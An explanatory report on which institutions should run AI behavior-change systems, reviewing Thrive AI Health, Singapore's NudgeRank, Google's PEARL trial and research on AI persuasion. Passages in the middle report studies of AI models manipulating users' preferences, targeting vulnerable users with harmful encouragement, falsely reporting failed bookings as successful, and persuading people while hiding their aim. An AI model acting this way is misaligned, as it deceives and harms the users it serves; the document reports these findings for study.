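# Which Institution Should Operate AI Systems That Aim to Change Population Behavior?

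## What are these systems, and why does it matter who runs them?

Behavior-change systems are software that selects messages, rewards or advice for each person to change what they do, such as how much they walk, how they drive or whether they get vaccinated. Insurers, employers, governments, nonprofits and technology platforms could all run such systems. An unusually ambitious plan for one came in July 2024 from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Arianna Huffington, founder of The Huffington Post and the wellness company Thrive Global.

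In *AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*, a *Time* opinion article, Altman and Huffington announced Thrive AI Health, a company that would build a "hyper-personalized" health coach. They wrote that 129 million Americans have at least one major chronic condition, and that treating such conditions takes 90 percent of the country's $4.1 trillion in yearly health spending. They argued that sleep, food, movement, stress management and social connection shape a person's health, and that an AI could improve all five by learning that person's habits in detail. The coach would use Thrive's "Microsteps", tiny daily acts meant to add up to habits, and users would share as much of their medical data as they chose. A parent might get a suggestion to take a ten-minute walk with the child after the 3:15 school pickup instead of a generic reminder to exercise. Altman and Huffington compared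 the project to the public works of the New Deal and saw a chance to "finally reverse the trend lines on chronic diseases."

Anyone would be able to download the coach as an app, but much of the sales plan relied on employers. Mikhail (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Thrive Global’s Arianna Huffington*, reported that Thrive Global's employer clients would get the product, and that talks were under way about reaching more people through drug companies and self-insured employers (firms that pay their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance). The person taking the advice would therefore often not be the one paying for it. Altman and Huffington wrote that "incentives are superpowers" and promised that people's data would be used for their own benefit, but did not explain what would make an employer or a drug company keep that promise.

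Critics mostly questioned instead whether a coach on a phone could do much about chronic disease at all. Sadowski (2024), in *Why an 'AI health coach' won't solve the world's chronic disease problems*, saw no guarantee that the AI would work, given the bias, errors and invented facts common in chatbots at the time. Sadowski argued that even a flawless coach would fall short, because it treats illness as the sum of personal choices, when access to care, good food and free time can matter far more. Slow Boring's *Can an AI health coach fight chronic disease?* made a similar argument, citing a study that found people without a high school education almost twice as likely to develop diabetes as people with a college education. It added that although nearly every American can look up dietary advice online, most of the improvement in American diets over twenty years took place in high-income households.

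These objections weaken the case for such systems but don't defeat it. A reminder cannot pay for groceries or shorten a shift, but Slow Boring also cited an overview of 85 reviews, covering 865,000 participants, which found that digital health programs generally improve exercise, diet and medication-taking. Tailored reminders worked especially well when combined with human support. The researchers could not establish how results differed by race and class, which is what the critics wanted to know. According to Mikhail, Thrive AI Health did plan to test its coach with underserved groups, and brought in Gbenga Ogedegbe, who directs a health equity institute at NYU Langone, to do so.

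Sadowski also recognized the idea from insurance. He had already predicted that insurers would bundle their policies with an AI life coach that reports back when customers ignore its advice. His existing example was Vitality, which makes behavior-change platforms for health and life insurance. Randall (2026) reported in *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* that the company has since brought a platform built on Google's Gemini models to US employers.

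The coach reached the market, though public figures suggest its use is modest. The Android version came out in July 2025. AppGoblin's *Thrive AI Health*, an analytics listing from spring 2026, estimates that it has about 1,700 installs and 150 monthly users. That estimate excludes iPhones and perhaps many people who reach the coach through an employer, so total use could be much higher. Thrive AI Health's listing on Apple's App Store offers meal plans, workouts and regular check-ins, and discloses that the app may link health data and location to a user's identity. Thrive Global promotes the coach on a homepage aimed at employers and healthcare organizations.

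Both backers have meanwhile become involved in other health products. OpenAI launched a health service inside ChatGPT, where by the company's count more than 230 million people a week already asked about health and wellness (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). In January 2025, Thrive Global announced a partnership with the drug maker Eli Lilly to share healthy-living tips where patients fill their prescriptions (Mikhail and Ajemian, 2025, *Arianna Huffington’s Thrive Global inks novel partnership with pharma giant Eli Lilly*). In October 2026, it joined the laboratory company Labcorp in selling a blood test that comes with daily Microsteps (Pennic, 2026, *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test*). Huffington now sounds a little less enthusiastic about AI in health. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) criticizes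 AI leaders for predicting an end to disease but still credits AI with the ability to personalize nudges.

### Nudges and the software that picks them

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They use it for any way of arranging a choice that predictably changes what people pick without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is texting someone a reminder of a vaccination appointment. Banning cake, taxing it, or offering a $300 insurance discount for getting vaccinated is not, because each removes an option or changes a price. Behavior-change systems often use both kinds of measures.

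A cafeteria manager arranges one counter for everybody, while software can choose separately for each person, many times a week. It does this in roughly three ways.

A recommender ranks messages that people wrote in advance. It estimates how likely each message is to get a response, based on what the user and similar users did before, and sends the one with the highest score. Streaming services order films the same way. A step-counting app with three hundred tips might show a night-shift nurse the one about walking before work ahead of the one about jogging at dawn. A government program in Singapore picks health nudges for residents in a similar way. The software can only send prewritten messages, so a reviewer can read every possible message before anyone receives it.

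Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Suppose a walking app can send a reminder at 8 a.m., at 6 p.m. or not at all. For the first few weeks, it tries all three at random and counts the steps the user takes in the next hour. If evening reminders bring 300 more steps than silence at the same hour, and morning reminders bring only 50 more, the app shifts most of its reminders to the evening. It still sends an occasional morning reminder in case the user's routine has changed. It can adapt the wording of its reminders in the same way. The steps are the reward, meaning the number the software is built to increase. A recommender can run entirely on old records, but this kind of software generates new data by experimenting on its users.

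A conversational coach uses a language model to write advice during a conversation with the user. Examples are Thrive's coach and the Google Health Coach, which Google (2026) released worldwide in May 2026 as part of a subscription costing $9.99 a month. A new user tells Google's coach about their goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries, and can change any of these later by telling the coach. The coach combines this information with sleep and fitness readings, local weather and, if the user shares them, medical records, and it sends suggestions without being asked. Nobody can read all of its messages in advance, because the coach writes them as it is used. Google instead tests the coach for safety, accuracy and other qualities, and takes advice from a panel of clinicians.

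These categories overlap. A single product might use a language model to write ten versions of a message, a recommender to choose among them, and reinforcement learning to decide when to send the chosen one.

### What an operator controls

The operator of a behavior-change system is the institution that has four powers over it. The institution sets the system's goal, such as more steps or fewer claims. It holds the data about the people the system tries to influence. It decides who receives messages, how often and through what channel. It also decides whether the system continues, grows or shuts down.

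Google holds nearly all of these powers over the Google Health Coach. Users have a real share in the first power because they state their own goals, but Google decides what the coach treats as good advice, runs the app and can withdraw the product. The US government plays a small part. *Google Health*, a listing on the official Medicare website, presents the app to people on the public insurance program but does not put the government in charge of it.

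The company that builds a system need not be the one that operates it. *Google Fitbit and Weight Watchers Team Up on Employer-Sponsored Weight Health* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Google, as the vendor, supplies wearables and AI health insights to Weight Watchers, which brings them into weight programs that employers sponsor. An employer can end the program for its own workers by withdrawing its sponsorship, even if it never sees their readings. Who holds the readings, and for how long, depends on the contracts. When the powers are split like this, the body that sets the goal and can end the program has the best claim to be called the operator, since a vendor that dislikes the goal can do little except withdraw.

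Each of the five candidates has some advantage as an operator. Insurers pay for illness and crashes, so they save money when members stay well and drive carefully. Employers lose work when employees are sick, often pay for medical care in the United States, and have regular contact with the people they would steer. Governments bear much of the cost of poor health and can claim a public mandate to reduce it. Nonprofits have a stated mission and no shareholders, though they still need funders. Platforms such as Google already run the phones, watches and apps that would deliver the advice.

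The choice of operator is disputed because operators' interests only partly overlap with users'. An insurer saves money when a member avoids a heart attack, but also when a member likely to have one moves to a competitor. An employer benefits from rested workers, but also from workers who answer email at midnight. Officials may prefer results that appear before the next election, and a charity may pursue the enrollment figures its donors ask for. A platform can profit from repeat visits that don't benefit the user. These conflicts aren't unique to AI, but a learning system makes them worse because it keeps adjusting what it sends each person to improve whatever metric the operator has chosen.

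One reply, that unhappy users can leave, is stronger for some operators than for others. It works reasonably well for someone who pays $9.99 a month and can cancel, less well for a worker who would lose an insurance discount by dropping out, and hardly at all for a citizen who dislikes how a government agency uses public records. This is a reason to compare operators one at a time.

### How to tell whether a program worked

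Comparing operators also means comparing their programs' results, which are easy to misread. Thrive Global advertises a 58 percent improvement in stress on its homepage, with no comparison group next to the figure. People tend to seek help when their stress is at its worst, so many would have felt better a few months later without the program.

Comparing participants with everyone else introduces a different error. Suppose some of a company's workers join a wellness program, a set of screenings, activities and rewards that employers and insurers offer to encourage healthier habits. Over the year, the workers who joined average $3,000 in medical costs and the others average $4,000. If the joiners already cost $1,000 less the year before, because healthier people are keener to sign up, the gap is no evidence that the program saved money. Researchers call this a selection effect, a difference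 that existed before the program but is mistaken for its result.

A randomized trial deals with both errors. The researchers randomly choose which 500 workers get an offer to join and which 500 form a control group that gets no offer. If the groups are large enough, they should start out much alike in health, income and motivation, and any general trend will affect both. A later gap larger than chance would produce is therefore probably due to the program. The comparison has to include everyone who got the offer, even those who ignored it, because counting only the people who took part would bring back the selection effect.

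Trials have limits too. One that counts steps for six months cannot show whether anyone avoided diabetes ten years later, and a result among office workers may not apply to bus drivers. Trials also need the operator's cooperation, because the operator decides who receives the program and would have to withhold it from half the people it could reach. An operator that already advertises good results has little reason to do that.

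## How does an operator's goal get into the system?

Singapore's government did allow a large comparison of this kind, on one of the biggest behavior-change systems in use. The system, NudgeRank, is a recommender that sends health messages as phone notifications, built by CueZen, a company founded in 2021. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes in unusual detail how the system works and reports that it has produced messages for more than 1.1 million app users a day since July 2023.

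*Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) identifies the app as Healthy 365 and the public body behind it as Singapore's Health Promotion Board. The app's terms of use (Health Promotion Board, *The Healthy 365 App*, 2026) describe the board as a statutory body that owns the app and may use AI to choose notifications. The board's specialists wrote the messages, and the board approved the trial. The board is therefore the operator, and CueZen is its vendor. About 885,000 residents, roughly a quarter of the country's adults, use the app each month, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2026). In March 2026, CueZen announced that the board had renewed its contract.

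### How NudgeRank picks a message

The process starts with a library of messages, and for the trial the board's specialists wrote 96, 31 about walking more and 65 about exercise that raises the heart rate. One suggests taking the stairs instead of the lift. Another tells people that nine in ten active participants in the national steps program average 5,000 steps a day. Whoever writes a message can limit who receives it, so that a reminder for inactive young adults doesn't go to a retiree, or to a young adult who has just started going to the gym.

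NudgeRank also takes in each user's age, body mass index and recent activity, the programs they have joined, and the earlier messages they opened or rated. It stores these facts as a graph, a network of 3.1 million points joined by 5.7 million links. A link might connect a user to the label "2,500 steps" or to a message they opened. Two people who have never received the same message can still be linked through their age group and step count, which helps the system make reasonable predictions about a new user.

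A neural network uses the graph to give every user and every message a vector, which is a list of numbers. The version in Singapore starts with 32 numbers in each list. To score a message for a user, the system takes the dot product of their two vectors, which means it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers. For a user with the vector (0.9, 0.2), a message with the vector (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a message with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the first message ranks higher. Training adjusts the numbers in the vectors so that the scores predict which messages people will respond to.

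Filters then trim the ranking. In Singapore, NudgeRank sends at most one message a day and skips any that the user received or rated "not useful" in the past week. Thirty percent of the time, it replaces the chosen message with a random one the user is eligible to receive. This adds variety and produces data about messages that would otherwise rank too low to be sent. The system then fills in personal details, such as last week's step count, and sends the notification. It records whether the user opens or rates the message and retrains every day on the new responses.

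### Opened messages as a stand-in for health

The board wanted a more active population, and that goal shaped the library. CueZen's team gave the ranking model a narrower goal. In an early test, the team sent messages to about 100,000 people for four months. It then hid a quarter of their responses from several versions of the model and checked how well each version predicted them. The main measure was Precision@3, the share of a version's top three messages that the user had opened or rated. The team put the best version into service. It scored 0.0652, meaning users had responded to six or seven of every hundred messages it recommended, while the best of the simplest versions scored 0.0451.

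Steps and exercise didn't count toward that score. NudgeRank uses activity data to predict what a person might open, but a message that gets someone to exercise scores no higher than one they only open. Opens and ratings are a measurable proxy for the health improvements that the board wants. Chiam and colleagues justified using them by arguing that a message has to get someone's attention before it can change what they do. A prevented heart attack also leaves no record, while opens are plentiful and can be counted within hours.

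The proxy can still mislead, because it counts someone who opens the notification and stays on the sofa as a success, but counts someone who reads it on a locked screen and goes for a walk as a failure. During the trial, people opened 19.3 percent of the exercise messages and 8.7 percent of the walking messages, but open rates can't show which kind got more people moving. CueZen's team lists software that aims directly at health goals as a future improvement.

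Other research teams have chosen rewards closer to health. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed software for people with mildly high blood pressure that decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity. Its reward is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Alone, this reward would encourage too many messages, because a suggestion often helps at first but wears people out later. The team therefore added a running tally of recent messages. At each decision, the software multiplies the old tally by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a message since the previous decision. It uses the tally to estimate how much another message would reduce later rewards, and it tends to send one only when the expected benefit exceeds that reduction.

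In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose a different reward for ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to begin in fall 2026. Their software will try to improve people's answers to a weekly survey about how being active makes them feel, on the theory that people who enjoy exercise keep doing it. The drawback is that the software makes up to twelve decisions a week but receives at most one score, so it has to estimate how each decision affected that score.

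A message can be popular without being effective. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-day trial with 54 active participants, who rated messages personalized by a language model much higher. Only some of them completed surveys both before and after the trial, and the changes in their motivation to exercise were small and uncertain. Software that learned only from the ratings would have recorded a clear success.

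### What the Singapore trial found

NudgeRank's messages seem to have increased activity, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. The main text of *NudgeRank* reports that over 12 weeks in 2023, 84,764 people who were sent messages took 6.17 percent more steps and exercised for 7.61 percent more minutes than 84,903 similar people who weren't. The appendix shows that these percentages come from a much smaller group, people who had joined the board's physical activity program but not its nutrition program. *Co-Pilot for Health*, by Chiam and colleagues, gives the results for everyone.

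| Group | Sent messages | Controls | Daily steps | Weekly exercise minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity program only | 7,436 | 7,465 | 3,088 vs. 2,909 (+6.17%) | 50.6 vs. 47.0 (+7.61%) |
| Activity and nutrition programs | 77,328 | 77,438 | 3,900 vs. 3,827 (+1.89%) | 88.4 vs. 86.2 (+2.46%) |
| Everyone | 84,764 | 84,903 | 3,829 vs. 3,747 (+2.2%) | 85.0 vs. 82.8 (+2.7%) |

For the whole group, the gain was 82 steps a day, less than a minute of walking, and about two extra minutes of exercise a week. Both groups averaged about 4,070 steps a day in the week before the trial. By the twelfth week, the average had fallen to 3,820 among people sent messages and 3,736 among the controls, so the messages seem to have made the decline in walking smaller. Weekly exercise rose by about three minutes in both groups over the same period.

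Even this small gain may be partly due to people syncing their fitness trackers more often rather than walking more. A tracker's steps reached the board only when its owner opened the app, and one of the messages asked people to sync their trackers. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that data are missing for people who didn't open the app, but they don't estimate how much of the gain this explains.

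They also report that people who opened no messages walked 2,491 steps a day, while those who opened three or more walked 4,445. They call this a dose response, but a selection effect is a likelier explanation for most of the difference. The controls received no personalized messages and still averaged 3,747 steps, far more than the people who received messages and opened none. Keen walkers are probably more likely to open messages about walking, and opening the app also gets their steps counted.

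*Co-Pilot for Health* has six authors, four of whom worked for CueZen and a fifth who owned shares in it. The board supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The paper uses one-tailed tests, which test only for an improvement and so make it easier for one to count as statistically significant. The overall results would also be significant under the stricter two-tailed tests, but some of the weekly gains in exercise would not.

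A bigger limitation is that the trial compared NudgeRank's messages with no personalized messages. To test the ranking, it would have had to compare them with messages picked at random from the same library, because any reminder might have worked as well. Participants also received few messages. CueZen's system sent 1.12 million during the trial, or about 13 per person in 12 weeks, although both papers describe the messages as daily. Nearly two-thirds of the recipients opened none of them.

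CueZen's more recent claims are consistent with a small effect. The company says Singapore's residents took an extra 44 billion steps over 18 months. Across 1.1 million users, that is about 73 steps a day each.

### How a small change in the reward changes the message

The board and the people it messages both want more walking, so a poor proxy mostly wastes an opportunity. The choice of reward matters more when the operator wants something the user doesn't. Suppose an app can send one of three messages tonight. Message A suggests going to bed at ten. Message B invites the user to open the app and see which friends walked further today. Message C suggests trying a video appointment before booking a clinic visit. The scores below are invented.

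| Message | Benefit to the user | Minutes in the app | Sponsor's savings this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to bed at ten | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B: see how your friends did | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| C: try a video appointment | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The operator's goal affects only which message the software sends. Software that learns to maximize the user's benefit will send A, software rewarded for minutes in the app will send B, and software rewarded for the sponsor's savings will send C. All three messages are polite and mildly helpful, so a reviewer who read the whole library would have no reason to object to any of them.

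Many operators would combine several goals. Suppose the reward is the user's benefit plus *w* times the minutes in the app, where *w* is a weight that the operator sets. Including minutes is reasonable, since a coach can't help people who have stopped opening the app. Message A scores 10 at any weight because it adds no minutes. Message B scores 4 + 12*w*. At a weight of 0.4, B scores 8.8 and the software sends A. At 0.6, B scores 11.2 and the software sends B. The two messages tie at 0.5, so a slight change in the weight around that point can cut the user's benefit from 10 to 4, while the user sees only a different friendly message. Including a sponsor's savings can have the same effect. If the reward is benefit plus *w* times savings, C scores higher than A once *w* exceeds 1.4.

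The example favors the operator by assuming that the software can measure benefit. An app can count minutes exactly, but it gets data on sleep or blood pressure late, if at all. Suppose the data on benefit are so thin that the software can't distinguish a 10 from a 4 and treats A and B as equally helpful. Any weight above zero is then enough for the software to choose B. An operator that sincerely puts users first could still run a system that mostly maximizes screen time, and a platform that sells advertising would have little reason to correct it.

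### Changing what people want

The table also treats people's wants as fixed, but a system that talks to someone every day may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

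Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function, which scores how good each action is. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their simplest case, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one he is shown at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, and +100 after three. Any system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he didn't want that at the start.

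Stopping the software from planning ahead can create other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. Software that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing clickbait, while software that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Planning further ahead makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to work, but it also lets the software take their long-term downsides into account.

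Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find serious flaws in all of them, so choosing which version of Alice to obey doesn't solve the problem either. If the system follows a person's first preferences, it can hold them to views they would have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about assistants that follow a user's past preferences too closely while the world around them changes. If the system follows the person's final preferences, it can manipulate them into wanting whatever is easiest to provide. The most cautious of the eight goals allows influence only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to being left alone. When those versions disagree strongly, the system may be unable to do anything. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without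 having solved this problem.

More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system can influence a person's preferences. It would estimate how those preferences would have developed under some baseline, measure how far the system has moved them from that path, and cap both the change at each step and the total over a set period. If preferences are hard to observe, the same calculation can use the choices a person makes in a fixed situation. The cap on the total would catch slow drift that no single message reveals, but someone has to choose the baseline. The caps would also restrict changes that people welcome. ADAPT is designed to make exercise feel better, and a participant who came to love running would have used up much of the total allowed.

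These risks are modest for a system like NudgeRank, because it doesn't plan ahead and can send only what the board's staff wrote. A conversational coach that writes its own messages and learns from months of a person's reactions could do far more to change what that person wants.

### Singling out the people who are easiest to influence

A system can also raise its reward by treating a few people differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained language models that already had safety training, rewarding them for getting a thumbs-up from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or theft. In another, it handled travel bookings that failed because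 of an error the user couldn't see.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant said that failed bookings had gone through. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and past behavior. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. An operator that checked average results would probably miss this, although 2 percent of a million users is 20,000 people. A behavior-change system would also hold the kind of personal data that makes such users easy to find.

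The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the total, barely improved the therapist's behavior. It did improve the therapist's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

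These experiments used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and no real people. The researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

Evidence from real users supports one part of the argument, that people sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe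 risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study measured potential harm and couldn't follow most people to see what they did next. It also allows that some users may want to be told what to do.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested rewards closer to those of a business or a campaign by training two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Rewarding persuasion made harmful content such as deception more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. One model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9 percent to at most 1.4 percent, and its rate of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent. The other model's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.8 percent to 5.5 percent with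 one training method.

Some commercial products already manipulate people to keep them engaged. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often use emotional appeals when people try to leave, which keeps them talking longer. How much a system gains by tailoring its appeals to each person is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that personalization made AI more persuasive by about three percentage points in some studies but made little or no difference in others.

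## How much can AI change what people do?

The Singapore trial couldn't show whether NudgeRank's ranking helped, because it had no group that received messages picked at random. Google has since run a trial with such a group, called PEARL, which tested daily messages in its Fitbit app. Lee, Hegde and colleagues published the full results in November 2026 as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*.

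### Google's PEARL trial

Between February and June 2024, Google invited a random sample of Fitbit users in the United States to join an unpaid study. It enrolled 13,463 adults aged 22 to 60 who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days.

One group received no messages. People in the other three got one a day, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., from a shared library of about 155. Each message addressed one of six themes, such as planning, ability or having somewhere to walk. For the random group, a computer chose the theme and time at random. For the survey group, it chose themes more often if people had reported them as obstacles when they joined. Someone who rated their planning 2 out of 5 and their ability 4 out of 5 had barrier scores of 3 and 1, so they received about three planning messages for every one about ability.

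Reinforcement learning chose the messages for the fourth group. Each night, the software predicted how each of the 12 combinations of theme and time would affect each person's walking the next day. It usually sent the message it predicted would work best, and chose at random the rest of the time (apparently 20 to 30 percent) to keep learning. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a message, as a share of their usual count. If someone who usually took 5,000 steps took 5,500, the reward was 0.1. This reward is much more closely tied to health than NudgeRank's, which was based on whether people opened messages.

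The table shows the differences in daily steps, adjusted for each group's starting level. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning software vs. no messages | +296 | +210 |
| Learning software vs. random messages | +218 | +147* |
| Learning software vs. survey-based messages | +238 | +135* |
| Random messages vs. no messages | +78* | +63* |
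| Survey-based messages vs. no messages | +58* | +75* |

An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking. The researchers had chosen four second-month comparisons in advance as their main test, and none was statistically significant. The 210-step lead over people who got no messages was not one of the four. The preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2025), reports the same step differences and states more directly that the trial missed its primary goal. The learning software may still have done better than random messages in the second month. A 95 percent confidence interval for its lead runs from roughly −15 to +309 steps, so the true advantage could be zero or twice the estimate.

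Messages picked at random did little, so a good message library was not enough. Asking people about their obstacles did not help much either. Many of the survey group's messages were about places to walk, the theme users rated worst. Users' comments suggest this was because the messages often assumed that a person had stairs or sidewalks nearby.

The learning group's average rose by 676 steps in the first month, but the average among people who received nothing also rose, by 390. This may be because the trial recruited from late winter into spring, or because people join a walking study when they already intend to walk more. Without a control group, Google could have advertised an effect of 676 steps, more than twice the 286-step difference between the groups.

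### Who the PEARL result describes

Google's team analyzed only 7,711 people, or 57 percent of those it had randomized (both versions of the paper give 68 percent). Of the rest, 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 had too little step data. Most of the other 2,700 or so were apparently found ineligible, for instance because their Fitbits showed they already averaged more than 8,000 steps.

Removing ineligible people introduces little bias, because their eligibility depended on facts from before the trial. Removing those who quit or stopped wearing their Fitbits is riskier, since the messages could have affected who stayed. The analysis kept 59 percent of the learning group and 55 percent of the group without messages. The trial understates the effect if the people missing from the group without messages had mostly lost interest in walking, and overstates it if they were mostly keen walkers annoyed at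 getting no messages.

Of the participants analyzed, 86 percent were women, and all owned a Fitbit and had tapped on an invitation to a study. The result may not apply to men, people without wearables or people who would never volunteer. Sixty days is also a short time to study a habit, and the lead over people who received no messages shrank by almost a third between the first month and the second. The preprint acknowledges that the effects may not last long. Google's researchers designed and ran the trial, and the preprint says its data and code are proprietary.

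An earlier trial, DIAMANTE, reported a far larger gain. It texted people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, over a third of them recruited from public clinics in San Francisco. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 24 weeks, daily steps had risen 19 percent among people whose messages an algorithm chose, 1.6 percent among those sent random messages, and 3.9 percent among controls, who got only a weekly message about their mood.

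I would be a mistake to expect 19 percent elsewhere.

 

DIAMANTE had 168 participants, fewer than 60 per group, and the groups started at different levels. The learning group rose by 606 steps a day, from 3,197 to 3,803, while the random group rose by 59, from 3,698 to 3,757, so the two finished 46 steps apart. A group that starts low by chance tends to rise without help, which may explain part of the learning group's gain. People with diabetes and depression may also respond more strongly than the average Fitbit owner. PEARL, with 46 times as many people in its analysis, is still the better guide to what a large operator should expect.

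### AI coaches

A coaching program requires much more of people than a daily message does. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) reports the strongest trial of an automated program. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

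Researchers randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes either to Sweetch, an app that comes with a digital scale, or to a remote program led by human coaches. After a year, 31.7 percent of those referred to the app and 31.9 percent of those referred to the coaches had succeeded. Success meant staying below the diabetic range of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and meeting one of three targets: losing 5 percent of their weight, losing 4 percent while exercising 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points.

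This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a set margin, here 15 percentage points. The results make a gap of more than about 8 points unlikely, but the app's true success rate could still be a quarter lower than the coaches'. The trial also had no group without a program, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded on their own. A fall of 0.2 points in HbA1c is small enough that some people would probably have had one by chance. The coaches' group did slightly better on weight. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of such programs, reports that 20 percent of that group lost at least 5 percent of their body weight, compared with 16.9 percent of the app group.

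The app's clearest advantage over the coaches was participation. About 93 percent of people referred to the app started and 64 percent finished, compared with 83 and 50 percent for the coaches. This matters because fewer than 1 percent of eligible Americans join a diabetes prevention program (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, 2026).

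How much the AI contributed is uncertain. Lalani and colleagues surveyed people who had used the app for a year. Half said the digital scale helped them reach their goals, but only 29 percent said the same about the notifications, which were the part that reinforcement learning personalized. People who opened the app most often were more likely to succeed, but the researchers warn that motivation could explain both their use and their success. Younger and heavier participants used the app least.

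Stanford researchers tested Beebo, a language model in an exercise app named Bloom that, unlike Sweetch, coaches people through conversation. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) describes a four-week study in which 54 people used Bloom either with Beebo or without any language model. Both groups increased their activity by about the same amount. Those with Beebo became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that exercise was good for them, which might help them keep going, though four weeks is too short to tell. Other evidence on conversational coaches is limited. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies with a median of 66 participants, and only three of the studies collected objective data on activity.

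### Changing minds and changing conduct

Conversational AI looks much more powerful in experiments on political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further, and just under 10 after practicing against the AI.

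The AI's advantage seems to have come from how many claims it made. When the researchers limited it to writing messages at human length and speed, it tied with the debaters. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

Most of the change faded. The team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

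A changed opinion also may not lead to action. The same team had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both attitudes and behavior in 14,779 British adults. They told AI models to persuade people to sign a real petition without revealing that goal. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

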